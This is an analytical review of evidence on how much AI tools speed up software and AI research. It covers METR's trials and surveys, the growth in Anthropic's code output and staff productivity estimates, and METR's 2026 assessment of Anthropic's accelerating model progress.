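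Other problems could push the estimate either way. A developer running several agents will often work on something else while one of them finishes. AI looks slow if she records the whole wait, but very fast if she records only the minutes she spent giving instructions and checking the result, and she may forget the time lost switching between jobs. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, which completion times don't measure. Some had also begun to choose tasks that suit agents, so the time saved may exceed the value gained.

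METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. That seems right, since the most serious errors all make the estimate too low, but the true figure could still be lower. METR also thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who probably resemble the staff of an AI company more than the other participants do.

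The problem will get worse as the tools improve, because a better tool is harder to give up. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, still calls that trial the best available evidence on developer productivity and says that its measurements are unlikely ever to be repeated.

### A survey of speed and value

Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to work without AI to answer one, but they bring back the older problem of whether people know how much AI speeds them up. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers.

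To measure speed, METR asked people how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It measured value separately, with three questions. One was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

METR gives an example of how far the answers can diverge. A researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9 weeks. She can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters to her project.

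The median answer for speed was 3, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median reported gain was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. The gap between speed and value was smaller than METR had expected.

It is hard to know how reliable these numbers are. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and if people enthusiastic about AI were more likely to reply, the medians are too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. However, the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a sizeable benefit. METR treats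 this as weak evidence because most of the benefit goes to the employer.

The first trial was running in March 2025, so the survey answer for that month can be compared with the trial's results. The reported gain of 1.3 is close to what the developers in the trial felt and far from what METR measured. The comparison is loose because the two groups did different work, but it suggests that the survey answers reflect felt gains. In the trial, the felt speed-up was about 1.5 times the measured one. If the same error applied in 2026, a reported speed-up of 3 would mean a true speed-up of about 2, and a reported value gain of 2 would mean a true gain of about 1.3. Nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk since the trial.

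METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees themselves. It suspects that polls at Anthropic have produced inflated answers because staff think of the tasks they do now rather than the ones they did before AI.

### From open-source developers to AI researchers

None of these studies measured researchers at a leading AI company. Those researchers work in large systems that they know well, as the developers in the first trial did, but they also write many short scripts for single experiments, where AI probably helps more. They have had more practice with agents and can use models that the public cannot. Much of their time also goes to work METR did not time, such as choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. A slowdown on two-hour bug fixes in 2025 is therefore weak evidence against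 a large speed-up at Anthropic in 2026, and even a large speed-up on bug fixes would not show that research as a whole had become much faster.

The experiments also don't test whether AI can do research autonomously, because the developers chose the tasks, decided whether the code was good enough and answered to a human reviewer.

The newest controlled study, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), comes closer to AI research. All participants worked on making the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

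This design avoids the refusals, because everyone has a capable model and nobody can withhold a task that METR has set. But the 1.8 compares one model with another. It doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI, so it can't be compared with the 0.84 from the first trial. It also comes from a single task, in which success can be measured with a timer. And since METR counted hours of human attention, the saving in calendar time may have been different.

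A trial to measure how much AI speeds up research at a leading company would have to randomise whole teams. Randomising individual tasks encourages people to hold tasks back, and randomising individual people fails when colleagues share code. But a company has far fewer teams than tasks. If similar teams' output over the trial typically varies by about 50%, around ten teams with AI and ten without would be enough to detect a doubling reliably, but detecting a 20% gain would take about 120 of each. A trial of this kind is therefore feasible for effects as large as people now claim, at least if no team can opt out after being assigned.

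Experiments should measure finished research, because the amount of code is a poor substitute. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that had adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but the number of completed jobs did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more code needed revision. The firms did not adopt the tools at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it covers whole organisations, which METR's experiments did not. To measure finished research, an AI company could have senior researchers score each team's findings without knowing which teams had AI, then retest the claimed improvements in a larger training run.

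Six months would probably be a sensible length, because many findings take weeks or months. Teams that lose their agents would need time to adjust, so perhaps the first month should not count.

Contact between teams would still distort the result. If a team without AI uses a dataset or tool that another team built with AI, it gets part of the benefit, and the measured effect is too small. If teams with AI launch so many experiments that the others have to wait for chips, or give them too much code to review, the measured effect is too large. Fixed shares of the cluster and separate reviewers would remove much of this distortion, but a company can hardly stop its researchers from talking about their results.

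The greatest obstacle is lost output. If AI doubles a team's output, taking it away for six months would halve what the team produces in that time. A company could more easily give each new model to a random half of its teams a few months before the rest. That would measure the gain from one model to the next, as METR's pilot did, but on real research instead of a set task. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* likewise argues for tracking what people add to AI's work as new models appear. The gains from repeated trials could then be multiplied together. Three successive 1.3-fold gains would make a total gain of about 2.2-fold, although the error in each estimate would carry over into the total.

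## Anthropic's code output and staff estimates of their own speed

Without timed experiments at Anthropic, estimates of how much AI speeds up its researchers are based mostly on the amount of code staff produce and how much faster they believe they work.

### The eightfold rise in code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter as they had in 2024. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

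The figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, and some of them may do no AI research. The average can also rise because a company hires more productive people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring is unlikely to explain the whole rise. However, employees may have adopted the tools just when they had a lot of code to write.

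### Kwa's calculation

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate how much more research could come from eight times as much code, and concluded that researcher uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and that AI doesn't use more lines to do the same thing. It also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work, and that they spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median of what people tell Kwa is reasonable. Finally, it assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half, which Kwa considers pessimistic.

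The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for output that depends on several inputs. It sets research output equal to the square root of the product of code and other work. METR applied the same formula to pull requests and documents. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

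This result depends heavily on the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. The uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share, so a share of one third gives an uplift of exactly 2, and a smaller share gives less. Kwa is very unsure of the 50% and writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The second version allows for different views on how well code can replace other work. For example, a researcher who can't decide between two methods might code both and compare them instead of thinking about it for a day. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when no replacement is possible and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. For each elasticity, Kwa calculated how much AI must have sped up coding to produce eight times as much code, and the resulting uplift.

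| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 2, where the algebra is easiest, AI that makes coding *g* times faster gives an uplift of (*g* + 1)/2 and multiplies code output by 2*g*²/(*g* + 1). If code output rises by a factor of 8, *g* is about 4.8 and the uplift is about 2.9.

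The uplift barely changes down the table because the size of the coding speed-up and the share of time spent coding offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move much of their time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code.

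These effects cancel so closely partly by luck. When the elasticity is near 1, the sensitivity of the uplift to the elasticity is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, where *M* is the factor by which code output has risen. This expression is zero when *M* is about 7.4, which is close to 8.

The third version drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. Kwa divides code into low-stakes work, such as a quick script for a chart, and high-stakes work, such as code for a large training run. In this version, the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, and neither kind easily replaces the other. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, AI must have made low-stakes coding about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33 as the low-stakes share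 rises from 30% to 90%.

### If code cannot replace other work

The calculation does not work at an elasticity of 0. Suppose every finding takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. A researcher with a 40-hour week spends 20 hours on each and produces one finding a week. If AI then writes her code instantly, she can spend all 40 hours on the other work and produce two findings, which need twice as much code as one. She has no use for any more code, so neither her code output nor her findings can more than double.

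In this case, therefore, code output cannot rise eightfold if researchers use their time sensibly. Kwa takes this as evidence that code can partly replace other work. He also argues that the elasticity is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI makes coding more than 23 times faster and that staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it.

Someone more confident that research needs fixed proportions could conclude the opposite from the same figure. On that view, the findings need at most twice as much code as before, so at least three quarters of the code Anthropic now merges adds nothing to research. The code count alone can't show which view is right. Kwa suggests measuring how staff now divide their time, since a coding share still near half would point to an elasticity of about 1. But it may be hard to say what counts as coding when an agent writes the program and a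 person reads the result.

### Longer code and less useful code

AI may simply write longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by the same factor, the company's real output has risen about 4.4-fold. The version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

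Kwa replies that the timing of the rise makes a much larger correction unlikely. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa argues that wordiness explains little of the increase from 2.5 to 8 because newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. This is a good argument, but its evidence about the newer models is anecdotal. Kwa also concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

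The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People take on these "Cadillac tasks" only because AI makes them quick. Production functions already give less credit to each additional piece of code, so they allow for some of this. Kwa adds that such code can't be worthless. If AI makes a job 25 times faster and a sensible person still bothers with it, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth, or 4%, of an hour of ordinary coding. That minimum is low enough that much of the extra code could still be nearly useless.

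Similarly, a team that can test ten ideas in the time it once took to test two may not make five times as many discoveries. It would if the extra ideas were as promising as the first two, but people usually try their best ideas first. A team that was already testing all its good ideas would make discoveries about as often as before, while writing more code and running more failed tests. Some of Anthropic's new code also goes into products. That code may be worth writing for the revenue, but it doesn't speed up research directly, and Kwa accepts that research would speed up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

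Kwa offers the least rebuttal to the objection that people don't allocate their time sensibly. Writing code with AI can be more fun than writing it by hand, so staff may do too much of it. Kwa considers this plausible and expects the distortion to grow as AI gets better.

METR's Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single number. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and that about half of what remains after adjusting for this might have very little value. That would leave real output at about 2.5 times the old level. With these corrections, none of which is extreme, the square-root formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

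The increase in output may also vary widely between engineers, which would lower the estimated average uplift. Suppose nine engineers out of ten merge three times as much code as before, and the tenth, who runs many agents, merges 53 times as much. The average increase is eightfold, for which the square-root formula gives an uplift of 2.83. Applied to each engineer separately, the formula gives 1.7 for the first nine and 7.3 for the tenth, an average of 2.3. This is lower because the formula counts each additional line for less than the one before.

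There are also reasons for a higher estimate. If AI makes the other half of the job just 1.3 times as productive, the uplift in the simplest version rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Weighing all this, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. A range of about 1.5 to 3 seems a fairer reading of the eightfold figure. Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort by having a model delete as many lines as it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do. The difference in how much it can delete would roughly measure how wordiness has changed.

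### From 8 times to 45 times

The code figure has since risen sharply. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing Anthropic's amended securities filing, reports that code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and that more than 90% of contributions in September came from Claude.

The square-root formula gives an uplift of 6.7 for 45. But 45 is far from 7.4, so the lucky cancellation in Kwa's calculation no longer occurs. With the same formulas, an elasticity of 0.5 gives an uplift of 3.7, and an elasticity of 2 gives 12. The lower result also requires AI to have made coding about 550 times faster. The assumed elasticity, which describes how well code replaces thought, made almost no difference in the spring but changes the autumn result by a factor of about three.

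The assumption about quality has also become harder to defend. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent a tenth of the week reviewing colleagues' code. Reviewing 45 times as much at the same speed would take four and a half weeks of work every week. People must be skimming most of the code or leaving it to AI reviewers, so Kwa's concession about bloat fully applies. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Many staff also thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. These findings are some reassurance that the code works, but weak evidence that anyone needed it. If only a tenth of the code in the third quarter did useful research work, the square-root formula would give an uplift of 2.1.

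Anthropic's spending offers a further clue that doesn't depend on counting lines of code. According to Business Standard, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay, since April. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic evidently believes its own work justifies this much computing power. However, the comparison overstates what the use costs Anthropic, because running Claude presumably costs the company less than it charges customers. Much of the use is also for generating data or running evaluations rather than helping individual researchers.

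### Staff estimates, from 1.5 to 12

Anthropic has also repeatedly asked its staff how much AI helps them. In a 2025 survey, engineers and researchers said they used Claude for 60% of their work and were 50% more productive, an uplift of 1.5. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card, published that November, reported a median uplift of 2 among heavy users. The mean was above 3 because a few people gave very high answers. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the mean uplift was 2.5 in a survey of 16 people.

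Staff estimates doubled from a median of 2 for Opus 4.6 to a geometric mean of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average.) Anthropic later described a March 2026 poll in which 130 people across its research teams compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

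Staff estimates for the strongest internal model averaged about 12 in October. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which would put the earlier estimate at about 6.

| Date | Model | Who answered | Estimated uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Claude models then in use | Engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 |
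| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 people in research teams | Median about 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | About 6 |
| October 2026 | Strongest internal model | Users, in informal polls and interviews | Mean about 12 |

The samples and questions changed too much for the table to show a growth trend. However, the choice of respondents probably doesn't explain the rise from 2 to 4, because the earlier answers came from heavy users and the later ones from a broader group, who would presumably benefit less. In October, the choice of respondents would presumably have raised the estimates, because they came from people using the most capable model.

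Staff estimates have grown roughly in line with the uplift that the square-root formula derives from code output. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, code per person rose from 5.8 to 45 times its old level, which the formula converts to a rise in uplift from 2.4 to 6.7, a factor of 2.8. The staff estimates tripled between March and October. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because staff may well base their estimates on how much code they see their agents produce.

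### What the answers may combine

When Anthropic first published the figure of 4, in April, Redwood Research objected that the company had not disclosed the question or how long people spent answering it. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic as much as having everyone work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It thought well-informed employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR (2026) had similar doubts about the sample and framing of an internal survey on Opus 4.6.

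Some staff may have reported their speed-up on the tasks they give to AI instead of their speed-up over the whole week. METR's 2025 trial showed that people can misjudge even the speed-up on single tasks.

Other answers may include work that nobody would have done by hand. In the 2025 survey, 27% of the work staff did with Claude was of this kind. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. If supervising this took a month, the engineer could truthfully report working 48 times as fast that month. But Anthropic probably would not have paid anyone to fix those errors for four years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

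Anthropic tried to exclude such work from the March poll by asking about projects people would have worked on regardless. It's unclear how many respondents kept to that condition, and Anthropic suspects that many didn't think carefully about the definition.

The choice of definition could explain most of the gap between 12 and 2. Suppose a researcher spent half her time coding before AI and still does, and AI makes coding 23 times faster but doesn't help with the rest of her work. Her present week's work would take 12 weeks without AI, so she could honestly answer 12. Her uplift is 4.8 when measured in value with the square-root formula, and 1.9 when measured on the mix of tasks she had before AI. If the respondents in March were also thinking of their present tasks, their answer of 4 would correspond to a value gain of about 2.6, close to Kwa's estimate from the code.

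Extra output speeds up the company only if colleagues can check it, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and a count of finished tasks may not include the time this takes.

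Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because individual gains don't add up to a faster company. In a passage thezvi quotes, METR still judged the surveys and interviews to be consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is a weak test, since uplifts of 4 and 12 could both pass it.

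## METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic

Code counts and staff estimates describe how productive researchers are. For its November 2026 assessment, METR also examined the models those researchers produce. If AI is making Anthropic's research much faster, the company's models should be improving faster than they used to, even if its staff misjudge their own productivity.

### Eleven weeks of access

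METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to find out whether capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon limit it.

thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for its models, including unreleased ones, along with sample tasks and answers. It also shared data on the computing power used for training, gains in the efficiency of its methods, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and which employees had contributed to which advances. METR read internal surveys and documents about research done by AI, and interviewed about 15 key employees. The two sides agreed on the scope of the interviews in advance and excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show METR at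 all.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff frequently, collected data for them, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also made METR's assessment partly dependent on employees of the company being assessed.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to the Associated Press story published by KSL as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, the small pieces of text by which they measure and bill AI use. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding of fast progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which result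 would have suited the company.

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on material Anthropic had redacted. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

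thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one, and wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. The hidden evidence may well be stronger overall, but some of it points to causes other than AI. In one interview passage, an Anthropic researcher names a favoured explanation for the acceleration, and the public version shows only that it was a "redacted non-AI factor".

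Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on commercial grounds and partly because of the risk of helping other developers go faster. In his statement, which ETV Bharat carries in full, he said that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence and that he shared many of them. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### How the index works

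METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores on a single benchmark are a poor guide to the pace of progress, because they flatten as models approach 100%. A model that improved from 90% to 95% may have advanced as much as one that improved from 40% to 70%.

Epoch AI deals with this in its index by estimating a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a* for each benchmark. It assumes that the share of answers a model gets right is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because the benchmarks that models share connect the others.

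On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 150 would get half the answers right. If the steepness is 0.15, a model at 160 would get 82% right and a model at 170 would get 95%. The first ten points of capability add 32 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 13, but both count as equal progress on the index. As models master the old benchmarks, harder ones extend the scale.

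Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that a benchmark counts as difficult if language models do badly on it, whether or not people find it hard. Anthropic applies the method to a mix of public and internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, and outsiders cannot recalculate them.

A point on the index has no natural meaning, but each time models have gained a given number of points, the length of task they can complete has multiplied by the same factor. If that relationship holds, when models gain points twice as fast, their task length doubles in half the time.

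### From two lines to a factor of 1.9

To measure acceleration, METR plotted the models' scores against time and fitted one straight line up to October 2025 and a steeper one after it. The acceleration factor is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. METR estimates the factor at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The second line rises by about 29 points a year, so the estimate implies that the first rises by about 15.

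In a passage quoted in NewsBreak's copy of the Associated Press story, METR restated the result by saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year roughly matched its progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the first line ends. Anthropic had published a similar calculation in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that announcement, reports that growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86, if the first line ends at Claude Opus 4.5. If it ends one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate was so high because very few models remained to determine the later line.

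METR had more models, including three unreleased ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. These models come at the end of the second line, where each score affects the slope most. Companies' unreleased models also tend to be ahead of their public ones, so if the chart includes more unreleased models in its last few months than in earlier years, the second line will be slightly too steep. The effect is probably small, because two of the unreleased models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. Subtracting 1.7 points from a year's gain of 29 would lower the factor from 1.9 to about 1.8.

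The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. It does not account for the possibility, which METR raises according to Infobae, that Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow and so exaggerates the speedup. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, its present pace would be only about 1.5 times its normal pace.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects the hidden evidence and doubts about the index. METR's team had some disagreements, but most people who worked on the project came to hold this view.

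METR had initially thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising. Good ideas become harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from increases in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace. Other forecasters had similar expectations. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate is somewhat more persuasive because METR had expected a lower one.

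METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and a slope fitted to a whole year would miss most of an increase that began in the last two months. Index scores had also at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### One large model or a faster trend

The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it trained a much better model, and otherwise rose at the old pace. A line fitted across the jump is steeper than a line fitted to the scores before or after it, so the chart could show an acceleration even if research never sped up.

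The obvious candidate for such a jump is Mythos Preview, the first model in a new class above Opus. It scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from the published chart that the best score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At the old pace, that would have taken about half a year. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research, and the analysis suggested that the company might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one model.

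Opus 4.7 gives this explanation only limited support. It was announced nine days apart from Mythos Preview and scored only one point above the old trend, well within the normal variation, which showed that Mythos Preview was exceptional among the models of that spring. But Mythos Preview had little time to speed up the research behind Opus 4.7, so the result could not show how fast Anthropic's research would go once its staff had been using the new model for months.

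The scores of later models are a better test of whether Mythos Preview caused only a jump. If it had, progress would then have returned to about 15 points a year. A year at that rate plus a 6-point jump comes to 21 points, or about 1.4 times the old pace. METR's second line rises by 29 points, so a jump of that size accounts for less than half of the extra 14. thezvi considers the jump explanation defensible based on public models alone, but not when unreleased models are included.

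A combination of a jump and a steeper slope is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. The data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the factor is 1.69. Both values lie inside METR's confidence interval. dprkay excluded the smaller Sonnet models from these versions, and the exercise was informal, with few data points and large errors, so it cannot show that a jump took place.

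Anthropic's models outside the Mythos class, nearly all of them Opus models, have recently improved by almost 35 points a year, while the Mythos models have improved by 27 to 29. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models are catching up partly because Anthropic can now train them on the output of Mythos models, a technique called distillation. If so, the Opus trend overstates the pace of research, because some of the gain had already been made in the Mythos models. Distillation would not explain the Mythos models' own progress.

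Epoch AI found a similar pattern in an earlier acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best fit on three measures of capability. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. However, several other curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Which explanation is right matters most for forecasts. Anthropic's models would gain about 15 points over the next year if there was only a jump, about 25 if there was a jump and dprkay's steeper slope, and 29 if METR's second line continues. The later models are strong evidence against a jump alone. The public data can't distinguish between the other two explanations, but under either one, research is now going at least 1.6 times as fast as before.

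dprkay's own conclusion is that the pace has indeed doubled, but only recently, and that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times the old one.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A steeper line shows that progress is faster, but the cause could be more chips, more people, better ideas or AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

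Anthropic's training runs have been growing for years, and that growth already contributes to the slope of the first line. If a company triples its training compute every year, it gets about the same benefit each year, and its scores rise in a straight line. Compute bends the line upwards only if it begins to grow faster than threefold a year. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, so it could check directly whether that growth had sped up.

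The finding suggests that Anthropic is getting more capability out of each unit of training compute than its earlier trend would predict. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus also considers efficiency gains a very large component of the acceleration, in a personal view quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The finding does not cover the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments or for running its agents. It also does not rule out that a single model was unusually large for its date, which would cause a jump in the scores.

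People can find more efficient methods without AI, so this does not show how much AI contributed. Anthropic has hired many researchers. Two of the 11 staff members quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. As with compute, steady growth in staff is already part of the baseline, so only faster growth would bend the line. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, but Anthropic's exact figures are not public. The redacted factor that one researcher favoured may also have been important.

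METR concludes that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It thinks AI's contribution has grown since then and now accounts for most of the acceleration, tentatively about 80%.

If AI explains 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for 0.72 of the added 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and the other causes alone to about 1.2. The table shows how much this result depends on the two estimates used to calculate it. Its columns use METR's central estimate and the two ends of its confidence interval.

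| AI's share of the added pace | Measured factor 1.5 | Measured factor 1.9 | Measured factor 2.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

AI doubles the pace by itself in only one of these six combinations. METR's assessment therefore supports the claim that the pace of progress has doubled more strongly than the claim that AI has doubled it.

AI's contribution could be larger than this, because the factor of 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% describes the end of that year. If AI contributed little at first and a lot by the end, the pace has probably risen during the year. For example, if other causes added a steady 0.3 times the old pace, and AI's contribution grew evenly from zero to 1.2 times the old pace, the average over the year would be 1.9 times the old pace, and AI would account for 80% of the increase at the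 end. But the pace at the end would be 2.5 times the old one, almost double what it would be at the same company without AI.

These numbers are invented. The other causes may also have faded as AI's contribution grew, which would leave the present pace close to 1.9. METR's judgement of about 2 lies between these cases. But METR's two findings about timing are hard to reconcile with a pace that rose once in October 2025 and has stayed constant since, unless one cause faded as fast as another grew.

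METR cannot observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, so the 80% figure is a judgement. METR based it on interviews, evidence that Anthropic redacted, and ruling out some explanations.

### Assistance and autonomous work

Staff had told METR that AI has so far contributed more by assisting people than by working alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a measure published by Anthropic itself, an index with six levels that range from work without AI to work that AI does entirely by itself. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of Anthropic's measured AI research at that level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator. Claude had not reached full autonomy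 in any measured area.

This agrees with what staff told METR and shows how quickly the balance is shifting. But an AI that "leads" a task still gets the task from a person. The rise to 26% is therefore mainly evidence of greater task continuity, since full research autonomy would also require the AI to decide what was worth doing. Anthropic also acknowledges that measures of this kind carry the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

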